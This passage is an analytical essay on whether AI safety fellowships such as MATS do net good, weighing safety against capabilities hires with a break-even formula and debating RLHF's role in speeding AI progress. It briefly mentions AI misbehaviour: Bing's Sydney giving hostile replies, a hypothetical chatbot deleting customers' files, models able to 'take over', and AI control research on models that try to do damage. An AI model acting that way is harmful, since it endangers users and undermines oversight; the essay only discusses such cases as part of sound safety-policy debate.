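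Some rejected applicants also apply again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Others will have joined a different fellowship. Researchers could handle this by grouping applicants by their first decision, whatever happened afterwards. The comparison would then measure the career effect of getting in on the first attempt, which is probably smaller than the full effect of the program.

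Comparing fellows with near misses also reveals little about the strongest fellows, because nobody comparable was turned away. This matters at MATS, which believes that most of its impact comes from its most promising applicants. A lottery among everyone above a certain standard would allow comparisons for more of the strongest fellows, but mentors would probably object. They choose the scholars they work with and give up research time for them (95% of those surveyed said an extra scholar would slow their own projects). A bootcamp without individual mentors could run a lottery more easily.

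No major training program has published a comparison of this kind. MATS already has applicant records, and MATS (2026) used application data from five programs, along with mentors' evaluations and alumni publications, to study how it should select fellows. To study how the fellowship affects careers, it would mainly need to find out where rejected applicants now work, and many of them have public profiles.

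## How many capabilities hires would cancel out one safety hire?

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants could show how many extra people a program puts into safety work and how many into capabilities work. To judge the program, one would still have to weigh the good that the safety hires do against the harm that the capabilities hires do. A simple way to express this is a break-even number, k: how many additional capabilities hires would cancel the good done by one additional safety hire. If a program causes s people to enter safety work and c people to enter capabilities work, its net effect, counted in safety hires, is:

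net effect = s − c/k

Suppose a program adds 20 people to safety and 30 to capabilities, and k capabilities hires cancel out one safety hire. If k is 10, the program does as much good as 17 safety hires alone (20 − 30/10). If k is 1, the result is −10, so the program does net harm. The program breaks even when k is 1.5, the ratio of capabilities hires to safety hires. This formula treats all safety hires as equally good and all capabilities hires as equally harmful, which is false but a reasonable place to start.

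### The published guesses

In 2023, MATS thought it would take 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers to cancel out one additional median MATS scholar working on safety. It argued that most capabilities researchers work on things that hardly matter and that safety has more easy discoveries left. MATS also thought it very unlikely that it produced even one to five median capabilities researchers per cohort.

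That second guess now looks too low. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview with MATS's co-director, put the number of alumni at about 446. If they divide as in the earlier illustration, about 45 would be in capabilities. That averages five or six for each of the eight or so programs that had finished by then, though the later programs were bigger. This barely weakens the argument, because at a k of 5 they would cancel only about one safety hire per cohort.

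The commenter who gave the 8:1 ratio in March 2026, under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, thought k was probably closer to 100, though 10 "isn't crazy". The comment doesn't explain why this guess is at least ten times the 2023 figure. At 100, all 45 capabilities alumni together would cancel less than half of one safety hire. Both guesses come from people at MATS, who have an interest in a high k, and nobody has tried to check either against data.

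In *Agrippa's Shortform* on the EA Forum, Agrippa asked why the effective altruism community treated capabilities researchers as respectable when so many of its members thought the work was terrible. A critic in the discussion attributed to Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the view that getting one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers "we tolerate/enable" seems worth it. That would put the break-even number above five, since Ngo was describing a good trade. The critic was paraphrasing Ngo, and accepted the arithmetic but found the attitude behind it disturbing.

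Four years later, someone who had argued in that discussion for more tolerance wrote that the other side had been "significantly closer to the correct position than I was", and that everyone should have asked whether alignment and capabilities research can be clearly separated. If they can't, k has no definite value, because nobody can say which hires belong in s and which in c.

### A worked example

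In the earlier illustration, 400 of the 500 alumni work in safety and 50 in capabilities. If MATS caused all of those careers, it breaks even at a k of 1/8, so its net effect is negative only if one capabilities hire does more than eight times as much harm as one safety hire does good. Few people would believe that of an average hire unless they thought safety research achieved almost nothing.

But MATS surely didn't cause all 400 safety careers, since many scholars were already heading that way. Suppose it caused a quarter of them and all 50 of the capabilities careers. Then s is 100, c is 50, and the program does net harm if one capabilities hire does more than twice as much harm as one safety hire does good. This assumption is deliberately unfavorable to MATS, which believes most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway. If MATS caused a quarter of the careers on both sides, the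 threshold would be eight again.

A harsher critic could also reclassify half of the remaining safety jobs as capabilities jobs, on the grounds that safety work inside a frontier lab mostly helps the lab. Moving those 50 people makes s 50 and c 100. The program then does net harm if k is below 2, meaning that fewer than two capabilities hires would cancel out one safety hire.

| Assumptions | s | c | Break-even k | Net if k = 1 | Net if k = 5 | Net if k = 10 | Net if k = 100 |
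|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program caused every placement | 400 | 50 | 1/8 | 350 | 390 | 395 | 399.5 |
| It caused a quarter of safety placements, all capabilities placements | 100 | 50 | 1/2 | 50 | 90 | 95 | 99.5 |
| As above, with half the safety jobs reclassified | 50 | 100 | 2 | −50 | 30 | 40 | 49 |

The program comes out ahead in every row under any of the published guesses for k. To get a negative answer, a critic has to reject those guesses or reclassify more safety jobs as capabilities jobs. Reclassifying three quarters of the 100 safety jobs would leave 25 people in safety and 125 in capabilities, and the break-even k would be 5, the bottom of MATS's range. Reclassifying has a large effect because each person moved lowers s and raises c.

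It is also a strong claim about those people. The last row of the table assumes that a reclassified safety researcher does no good and as much harm as someone on a pretraining team. A milder view is that the researcher does the full good of a safety hire and half the harm of a capabilities hire. At a k of 5, that researcher is worth 0.9 of a safety hire (1 − 0.5/5), and the program's total barely changes. So anyone who accepts a k of 5 or more and still thinks lab safety jobs are harmful must believe that the safety research itself is worth very little, not just that it has harmful side effects.

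The formula can also describe one career. A participant in Agrippa's discussion argued that capabilities work is often the best way to gain skills for safety work, and that spending half a career on each is probably much better than staying out of AI. That split does more good than harm whenever k is above 1. But the reply was that most people may never reach the safety half. If those who never switch spend their whole careers on capabilities, the plan does more good than harm on average only if more than a third of the people who try it switch at a k of 5, or more than two thirds at a k of 2. Nobody has published how many people switch.

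### Does a better ratio make the world safer?

The usual argument for a high k is that safety is the smaller field. Another commenter on Bergal's post illustrated this with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program sends 500 people into each field, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter called this "much better" and thought it very pessimistic to assume that a program would lose half its graduates to capabilities.

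A program improves the ratio if it adds fewer capabilities people per safety person than the world already has. With the commenter's numbers, adding 1,000 people to capabilities and 100 to safety would leave the ratio unchanged. On this argument, k equals the existing ratio of capabilities to safety people, so it depends on the size of each field.

People working on safety are easier to count than capabilities researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety and 500 on non-technical safety in 2025, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers, k is about 9 counting the whole safety field and 17 counting only its technical part. A k of 100 would require 60,000 to 110,000 capabilities researchers. There may be that many if the count includes everyone who applies machine learning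 at any company. But critics worry about jobs that determine how fast the most capable models improve, and surely fewer people hold those. If 5,000 do, k is below 5 counting the whole safety field.

The ratio also changes over time. If the number of capabilities researchers stayed at 10,000, k would fall from 25 in 2022 to 5 once the safety field reached 2,000 people. The capabilities workforce has certainly grown too, so k may not have fallen in practice. But a successful training program makes safety researchers less scarce, so a guess from 2023 may no longer hold.

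This assumes that the danger depends on the ratio of safety effort to capabilities effort. That would be roughly true if a 1% increase in safety effort reduced the risk by about as much as a 1% increase in capabilities effort raised it. One safety hire would then outweigh several capabilities hires, because the safety field is much smaller and each person is a larger percentage of it. But someone who worries mainly about how soon dangerous systems arrive cares about the number of capabilities researchers, however many people work on safety.

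Suppose 10,000 researchers would need four years to build a dangerously capable system, and that progress is proportional to their number. If 500 more join them, the system arrives about ten weeks sooner. If another 500 join a safety field of 1,000, that field completes about 5,700 person-years of work before the system arrives, compared with 4,000 if nobody had joined either side. If safety comes from accumulated research, the extra work is well worth the ten weeks. If it comes from things that take calendar time, such as passing laws, negotiating treaties or watching how weaker systems fail, the same ten weeks are lost for a much smaller gain.

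A third possibility is that neither change matters. If the problem needs 50,000 person-years, neither 4,000 nor 5,700 would be enough. A participant in Agrippa's discussion suggested that the outcome of the research may simply be "this is not safe", and that capabilities researchers would carry on regardless. More safety researchers might then make the warning harder to ignore, but the ratio of researchers wouldn't describe that effect well.

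Readers can use the same numbers to check their own estimate of k. The 10,000 capabilities researchers would need about 3,300 more colleagues to do four years' work in three. At a k of 5, it would take about 670 more safety researchers to make up for the lost year, which is more than the entire technical safety field in 2025. At a k of 100, it would take only 33. Someone who thinks that year is very valuable would not accept 33 safety researchers in exchange for it, so they should reject a k of 100 unless they also think the capabilities workforce is far larger than 10,000. Someone who thinks the year would be wasted anyway, as Bergal suspects it would have been, could accept the trade.

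### Which job, and who would have filled it

One person's effect is tiny either way. On the same assumptions, one extra capabilities researcher brings the system forward by about three and a half hours, and one extra safety researcher adds a tenth of a percent to the safety field's work. Whether k is high or low depends on which of these effects matters more, which isn't obvious.

But the effect of a capabilities hire depends on the role. 80,000 Hours' 2023 career review *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* judges that broadly advancing capabilities is probably harmful, but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, are not and could even be beneficial. It advises people to avoid some positions unless they feel "awesome" about the lab being a force for good. These include technical work that makes training very large models more efficient, through better architectures, optimizers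 or hardware. It also advises caution about marketing, commercialization and fundraising jobs because they feed hype. So k might be very high for a junior engineer who builds internal tools and well below 1 for someone who finds a way to train the next model with half the computing power.

80,000 Hours also gives reasons why some capabilities work might reduce the danger, in which case c/k would be a benefit. One is hardware overhang. If researchers hold back while the supply of chips keeps growing, later progress could come in a sudden jump, leaving less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this argument as a reason to push capabilities forward on purpose. It holds that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI above 10% should require much stronger evidence and much more extreme circumstances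 before speeding up AI progress.

The essay rejects another common defence, the argument from replaceability, on the same grounds. This argument holds that capabilities work does little harm if others would soon do it anyway. If a lab has a fixed number of openings, a MATS alumnus who gets one displaces the next-best candidate, and the harm is only the difference between what the two would have produced. If the next-best candidate would have been 80% as productive, 50 capabilities hires do as much harm as 10 who displaced no one.

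The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out what happens to the runner-up. A strong engineer turned down by one lab usually finds work at another AI company and displaces someone else there, and at the end of this chain the industry has one more skilled person than before. Labs also don't have a fixed number of openings when they are short of people they want. Almost everyone who joins a lab can say that someone else would have done the work a little later. Three and a half hours per person is negligible, but across 500 people who reason this way it adds up to the ten weeks.

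Replaceability also reduces the effect of safety hires, though less when the job is hard to fill. Suppose MATS caused 100 people to take safety jobs that would otherwise have gone to people half as good. Then s is effectively 50. If the labs' runners-up are 80% as good as the people the labs hired, c is 10, and a capabilities hire would have to do more than five times as much harm as a safety hire does good for the program to do harm overall. If instead the safety runners-up would have been 90% as good, and the labs would otherwise have found only half as much talent, s is 10, c is 25, and the threshold falls to 0.4. The first case seems more realistic for research jobs, since safety organizations complain that few of their many applicants have the skills they need. The second might fit an entry-level safety job that draws hundreds of good applicants.

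### Outliers

All of MATS's estimates of k are for median researchers. A commenter on Bergal's post who thinks most current alignment work is useless said that most work in any field is useless. If that is true of both safety and capabilities work, nearly all the good and nearly all the harm come from a few people, so comparing median researchers is not very informative.

The best-known positive outlier is Marius Hobbhahn, who says his organization, Apollo Research, would not exist without MATS. The formula counts him as one safety hire. If an organization like his employs 30 people, he should count as 30 minus those who would have worked on safety anyway. Some of them probably would have, but the result would still be far above one. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded safety organizations or research teams, which would be 50 people out of 500. If each of them added an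 average of two people to the field, that would double the s of 100 in the second row of the table.

Ryan Kidd of MATS builds on this in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He expects growing the field to do more good on net, even if it lowers the average quality of researchers. He thinks grantmakers and later-stage programs such as ARENA and MATS could turn away people who aren't good enough, and funders could slow the growth as a last resort. That addresses bad safety research, but the people turned away keep whatever training they have had, and some of them will be good enough for a job at an AI company.

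The most harmful outlier would be a graduate who founds another frontier lab. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues, with considerable uncertainty, that the safety movement's part in founding the leading labs had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". If one graduate founded a lab that brought dangerous systems forward by a year, the harm would equal that of 3,300 extra capabilities hires by the earlier calculation, or about 670 lost safety hires at a k of 5.

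Whether the program's net effect is positive could then depend on the chance that some alumnus founds such a lab. In the first row of the table, the net effect at that k is 390, and a chance of nearly 60% would cancel it. In the last row, the net effect is 30, and a chance of about 4.5% would be enough. Placement data can't show whether the chance is 4% or 0.4%. New frontier labs are rare and need billions of dollars, which is a reason to favor the lower number, but people from the safety movement have helped start three of them.

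A safety program can't choose its outliers in advance, but it can affect which kind it is likely to produce. A fellow who learns to run experiments on model deception is more likely to found another Apollo than a frontier lab. Spending the summer making reinforcement learning more efficient better equips a fellow to do large-scale harm, even if the program is labeled as safety training.

### When AI systems do part of the research

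The estimate of three and a half hours assumed that a lab with 5% more researchers makes progress 5% faster. AI researchers doubt this. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, from the research organization Forethought, reports interviews with several of them about how much AI could speed up their field. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. Experiments need scarce computing power, so an extra engineer may mostly lengthen the queue. That would make the typical capabilities hire less harmful and k higher. The exception is again someone who makes training or experiments more efficient, because they ease the shortage for everyone else at the lab.

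AI systems that can do research would also raise k. When a lab can assign routine engineering to AI agents, an additional ordinary engineer matters less. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. If so, human safety researchers would stay useful for longer than human capabilities engineers. Exceptions may include AI control, which aims to stop a model doing damage even if it tries to, and tests for dangerous abilities, since both benefit from doing a lot of work quickly.

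The forecast is otherwise bad news. A tenfold speedup in capabilities would shorten the time left for safety work far more than any training program's graduates could, whichever jobs they took. The debate over graduates would then matter less than whether automated safety research can keep up.

Automation might also make many new safety researchers useless. A commenter on Bergal's post, who expected AI to outperform top human experts around 2028, guessed that about half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems" in research ability. If the guess is right, s halves. But the same should apply to capabilities recruits, since an engineer whom AI has overtaken adds nothing to a lab either. If both s and c halve, the break-even k stays the same and the program's net impact, good or bad, is half as large.

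Another commenter replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. On this view, most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might be done about it, and automating research wouldn't make that less valuable. A third commenter thought newcomers would still need research skills, because otherwise mentors and collaborators would gain nothing from working with them. If most of the impact comes from explanation and policy, k could be high for people who do that work well and low for the technical researchers whom MATS mostly trains.

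A delay in starting work matters more if powerful AI is close. Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, become useful within a year of getting involved, and infers that most capacity building is worthwhile even if powerful AI arrives very soon. But a lab that wants engineers can hire a fellowship's graduate within weeks, while a graduate who goes into safety research may live on short grants for a year before finding a stable post. If only three years remain and the safety researcher gets little done in the first, they do about two years of work to the engineer's three. That would lower k by a third, for example from 10 to about 7.

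## Does safety work inside a frontier lab also advance capabilities?

Many graduates who join frontier labs describe their jobs as safety work, so the harm a program does depends partly on whether that work also advances capabilities. Geoffrey Irving, who did safety work at OpenAI and DeepMind before moving to UK AISI, wrote that the safety research labs do makes AI safer but also "speeds up the overall rate of progress". He thought the case for doing it anyway was right in many instances, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". Richard Ngo, who has also worked at both companies, quotes him in *What just happened?* (August 2026), which argues that safety researchers did much to push AI forward over the past decade. People disagree about how much these researchers contributed to that progress and what the world got in return.

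### How safety work can speed up AI

Some safety work improves AI products. Sam Marks leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Commenting on Ngo's essay, he pointed out that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A chatbot that ignores instructions or makes things up annoys customers and is also a small example of a model not doing what its makers intended. Marks thinks it basically inevitable that progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell, and that sales will pay for more capable models. But he also thinks labs still compete mainly on intelligence, since a very smart model is valuable even if it is not very aligned.

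Other safety research produces methods that capabilities teams can use. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to supply when a program can check whether code runs but hard for a strategy memo or a research plan. A reliable way to grade such work would help people catch a model's mistakes, but also let a lab train the model to do the work better. Ngo thinks this kind of grading could be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He expects most of the research on it to be good enough to train current models but not to supervise much stronger ones. He similarly worries about training models to do alignment research, because a model good at that will be good at capabilities research too. In an earlier essay, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he listed this among the mistakes the field seems likely to repeat.

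It is hard to separate safety progress from capabilities progress even with the field's own benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. A co-author, commenting on Ngo's essay, said that about half the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general capabilities. A lab can therefore raise its score on many safety tests just by training a bigger model, so a rising score is poor evidence that anyone did useful safety work. The correlation doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, since greater capability may raise safety scores without safety research raising capability.

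Researchers also carry what they know from one lab to another. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind when, according to Ngo, most senior people at DeepMind doubted that language models were the way to powerful AI. Irving told them they were falling behind and in 2020 helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

Finally, a reputation for safety can help a lab hire. Trying to restate Ngo's view, Marks imagined a recruiter telling an engineer that joining the company's capabilities side would indirectly support safety research like Marks's. Marks thought the worry made sense, though he preferred to stay out of public disputes over who deserves the safety label. He also mentioned that Anthropic already has many capabilities staff who care about safety. Some of them may have joined because of the company's reputation, but nobody has published a count. A reputation for safety presumably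 also helps with investors and with officials deciding whether to let a company release a model, though there is even less evidence for that.

### The case of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented example, and both sides cite it. A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers ask people to compare its answers and pick the better ones. They train a reward model to predict those choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This lets a limited number of human judgments guide a much larger amount of training.

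Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 and explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they judged well. He expected this to break down eventually, because people can't foresee every consequence and because a system might behave well until it was able to do serious harm. He wanted researchers to work on remedies, such as AI assistants to help the human judges. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong later. He decided to show that the basic version worked.

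The first project, in 2017, went surprisingly well. Irving then started a team that applied the method to language models, and Christiano took it over and refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. Some of the team then built it into OpenAI's products, which led to the InstructGPT model. Meanwhile, other OpenAI staff built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined the company in 2021, remembers hearing an argument that WebGPT was alignment work, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. That argument drew in several researchers who cared about alignment. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, reused much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

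DeepMind and Anthropic took similar paths. Irving led development of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with RLHF, and Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later Gemini models. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose language assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was creating the system it proposed to make safe.

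Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by only a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He argued that RLHF mattered little to the labs' income at the time, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway.

Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF was the main difference between it and its less successful predecessors. Christiano replied that it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it far easier to try, and that it went viral because most of them hadn't noticed how good language models had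 become. After Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment as $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have raised the total by 2% to 5%, and guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without its release. Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT was several times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go toward building very general systems. He also saw a small chance that the release had made the race between companies much worse.

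Whether RLHF deserves the credit for ChatGPT is hard to settle. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that its human raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the small model had learned from the raters' preferences, and Ngo accepted that correcting for this could greatly reduce the gap. Christiano compared two successive OpenAI models, one tuned on examples and the other with RLHF, and saw only a modest improvement, though OpenAI may have changed other things between them. Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies. Microsoft seems to have released it without RLHF, and Habryka doubted that such a product could make money. This evidence is suggestive, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how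 Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

In the earlier model, 10,000 capabilities researchers need four years to build a dangerous system, so changing the timeline by one to four weeks is equivalent to adding or removing about 50 to 190 of them. If five capabilities hires cancel one safety hire, RLHF would have had to do as much good as 10 to 38 ordinary safety researchers to break even, assuming it was responsible for the whole effect of ChatGPT. Under Christiano's estimate of a few days, it would have had to do as much good as about four. People who think RLHF gave the field its first practical tool for making models behave could believe it did enough good under either estimate, while those who think it mostly hides bad behavior, so that labs stop looking for deeper problems, could believe it did too little under both. Christiano responds that a lab without RLHF would have covered up the same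 problems with cruder methods.

Christiano's defense that others would soon have developed RLHF implies that his work did little good as well as little harm. When a commenter raised this, he replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to the acceleration of capabilities too. John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's example. Habryka answered that Schulman had safety motives of his own and might not have worked on the method if someone had convinced him that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

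### Ngo's essay and the replies

Ngo also makes a broader criticism of how safety researchers reasoned. Christiano's early theoretical work tried to solve alignment directly, and his work on RLHF was meant to prepare the way for that. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, argued that alignment research needed stronger models to work on, and he led the effort to scale up GPT-3. Each step made some sense given the one before, but Ngo argues that by the end people could describe building the most powerful model in the world as alignment work. He thinks prestige and closeness to power made such arguments attractive, and he includes himself among those taken in.

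Ngo makes a similar point about the overhang argument, which holds that progress now prevents a sudden jump later. Safety researchers have used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of what AI can do, always assuming that something else would limit progress. Ngo says that if they are willing to speed up every input, nothing is left to limit it. Several commenters replied that he had misread the argument. Its defenders accept that dangerous AI would come sooner, but they say that the final stretch, when models are strong enough to study but not yet able to take over, would last longer because less computing power would be available. Marks, who defends much else in Christiano's record, found the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

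The essay doesn't show that safety work at labs did net harm. Ngo says he can't reliably judge whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. Commenters told him he needed to estimate the harm if he wanted to discredit the people who caused it, since those people had always said the benefits were larger. He answered that such estimates are so uncertain that people can use them to justify almost anything, and that the field should treat them as rationalization unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity. One critic thought this would rule out too many good plans. Ngo withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to delay a paper that helped set off the race to build bigger models, after a reader showed that OpenAI had held it back for about six months. When he learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs, had praised one of the early RLHF papers, he moved a little toward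 thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

Marks gave the most substantial defense. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and would change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. Many reason in readable text, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks that nobody can score automatically, including safety research. Marks credits at least part of this to the decision to build AI out of language models and to the alignment work done on them. Ngo agrees that several things have gone better than expected but thinks the field mostly got lucky. I know of no data that would settle the disagreement.

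A commenter called Raemon raised a problem that applies to today's graduates whichever side of the debate is right. Raemon argued that companies already have good reason to fix faults that customers, politicians and chief executives can see, so fixing them a year early gains the world little. The scarce work is on problems that nobody outside the field yet recognizes. Another commenter replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to want it fixed but not obvious enough for governments to halt development until somebody fixes it properly. He still accepted a weaker version of the argument, and thought that most technical people at Anthropic would probably do more good working for an outside or government evaluator.

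Safety research could also do harm by slowing down the more careful labs. According to a 2026 EA Forum argument, careful labs adopt new safeguards voluntarily and lose time, while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead. Without regulation, better safety research would therefore make a reckless lab more likely to be in front when AI becomes dangerous. The argument's proponent concedes that its weakest premise is that careful labs develop AI more slowly. RLHF is a counterexample, because it made models easier to sell and the leading labs all adopted it. The argument fits safeguards that slow a lab down or lose it customers, such as long testing before release. Those safeguards are also the least likely to speed up capabilities, so this criticism applies to different work than the criticism that safety research advances capabilities.

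### The work that needs a lab

Some safety problems are hard to study from outside a frontier lab. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field needed. They distinguished people at frontier labs who explore new safety ideas from people who build those ideas into the company's models. The builders have to reduce harmful answers, for example, without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and MATS concluded that nobody can study this outside a frontier lab. An outside researcher can show that a safeguard works on a small open model, but only the lab can find out whether it still works with its largest model, its training system and its customers.

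Marks thinks many safety researchers should get some experience of this kind. They would notice simple improvements that a theorist might miss, such as training tasks that are harder to cheat on, and they would know how to put a new safeguard into use quickly. What they learn can also help with longer-term problems, though the benefit stays with one company if they don't publish it. In the 2026 post *PSA*, LessWrong contributors complained that hardly anyone was working directly on aligning AI systems smarter than people. A reply objected that researchers who make a lab's current models more honest learn a lot about scalable oversight, but said that, regrettably, they often don't publish it.

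The argument that some safety work can be done only in a lab is a weaker defense of training programs than of the labs' safety teams. MATS's interviewees said those jobs require senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to acquire, and that labs tend to fill them with their own engineers. A new fellowship graduate is more likely to get an exploratory job, and organizations such as Redwood Research offer similar work. Marks's own list of good places for someone trying to improve the world includes Redwood, METR and the British and American government institutes, as well as the safety teams at AI developers.

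Defenders also say that labs will release models with or without good safety work, so it is better that someone does it. Microsoft's release of Sydney supports this claim. But another commenter on Ngo's essay said that a company can't ship a very destructive product without facing lawsuits, arrests or regulation, so aligning the current model is one of the main obstacles to selling it and starting on the next. How much lab safety work shortens timelines depends largely on whether the company would have released the model anyway. If so, a safety researcher makes it less dangerous and hardly speeds anything up. If its faults would have kept it off the market, fixing them brings the release forward. Both can happen at the same lab, which may release a rude chatbot but hold back one that deletes customers' files.

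### Judging one job

Someone considering a job can ask who will use what it produces. The job is at least partly capabilities work if its results mostly go to the team preparing the next product, and the case for calling it safety work is better if outside evaluators, regulators or researchers at other organizations can use them. Marks asks himself whether he would be glad if every AI developer had his results, and he takes a yes as a sign that he isn't mainly helping Anthropic win. He admits that he has been publishing less lately, partly because some of the work makes models more commercially valuable. Publishing research doesn't prove that it mainly helps safety, though, since the whole industry sped up after OpenAI published its RLHF research.

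Another useful question is whether the company would pay for the work if nobody there worried about catastrophe. Marks says that labs can often move engineers with no particular interest in safety onto alignment work that improves the product. Someone who takes such a job adds less to safety than the job title suggests, because the lab would have found someone else. *Defining alignment research* suggests looking instead for work on the worst things a model might do, and for work that tries to understand how neural networks function rather than just improve their performance. A company has less commercial reason to fund either.

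The effect on capabilities also depends on whether the work tends to delay releases or speed them up. A safety employee who tests models for deception and can hold up a launch may delay it by weeks, while one who fixes the fault holding up a launch brings it forward by weeks.

Tuning an assistant to follow instructions better does badly on all three questions, while evaluation work whose findings go to a government institute does well. Research on scalable oversight is mixed, because the product team wants it for training and the safety team wants it for supervision. The answers can also change after someone takes the job. In 2017 RLHF would have passed easily, because a few alignment researchers were its only obvious users, most of the field thought it impractical, and there was no chatbot to release. Five years later it would have failed every question, so anyone starting on a new method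 should also ask who is likely to want it once it works.

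## Can safety-minded staff make a frontier lab safer?

Some people defend lab jobs by arguing that a company building very powerful AI is safer if more of its employees take the dangers seriously, whichever team they are on. If this is right, a graduate who joins a pretraining team does some good just by being there, and the break-even arithmetic overstates the harm of a capabilities hire.

A commenter on Bergal's March 2026 post suggested that capabilities researchers who know about AI safety may be quicker to react to new evidence of danger and to move into safety work. The commenter added that these researchers may also misuse technical ideas they picked up from safety researchers, but guessed that the overall effect was good.

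### Why MATS wants its alumni in the labs

In a 2024 reply to readers of its winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS said it thought that helping researchers get jobs on lab safety teams was generally good. It wanted those teams to be larger and their members to have more research experience and be more "value-aligned", meaning more strongly motivated by reducing the risks of AI. It expected that labs would hire more safety staff overall if they had stronger applicants. Senior lab researchers could also work with a MATS scholar for up to six and a half months before offering a job, which is long enough to judge the person's motives as well as their ability.

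Training programs such as MATS increase the number of safety hires only if labs are short of good applicants. If a lab has a fixed number of safety jobs, MATS alumni mostly take jobs that other people would have filled.

MATS also discussed alumni who "defect" to pure capabilities work. It wrote that it would still prefer them to be more value-aligned, but that it has to weigh this against how much it improved their research abilities. It mentioned one alumnus who joined a lab's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as they could. The preference makes sense if the lab would have filled the job anyway. If not, the lab has gained an extra engineer, whose safety concerns would have to change something at the lab to make up for the added capabilities work.

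MATS sympathized with the concern that young researchers might lose their values at a lab, or struggle to promote a safety culture or warn of dangers there. It planned a workshop on lab safety culture for that summer.

One reader had asked MATS whether training people for labs was the best thing to do, and why labs attracted people so much more than policy work did. The reader said MATS had instead defended the claim that this training does more good than harm. MATS guessed that many people want to solve the problem themselves, that labs offer better pay and working conditions than similarly useful policy jobs, and that technical people tend to prefer technical work. It conceded that programs like its own might add to the problem if the labs kept hiring, which it thought unlikely. Two years later, the labs run their own fellowships to find more people.

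### What an insider can do

The most direct benefit would be influence over a company's decisions. A May 2024 copy of 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a leading AI company?* lists the chance to shape the lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the pros. The later version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), leaves this out of its summary. It advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it can be a bonus.

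The same review points out that suggestions for change carry far more weight when they come from someone who is very good at their job, and it recommends spending almost all of one's working time on doing that job well. This advice is harmless for a member of a safety team, but someone on a pretraining team who follows it earns influence by making AI progress faster.

Employees can also complain internally, blow the whistle or resign. 80,000 Hours thinks these steps often won't make a difference and could backfire, but that an employee who takes the issues seriously and talks to colleagues about them might help build a more responsible culture, especially at a small company. This is less likely to work at a frontier lab with thousands of employees.

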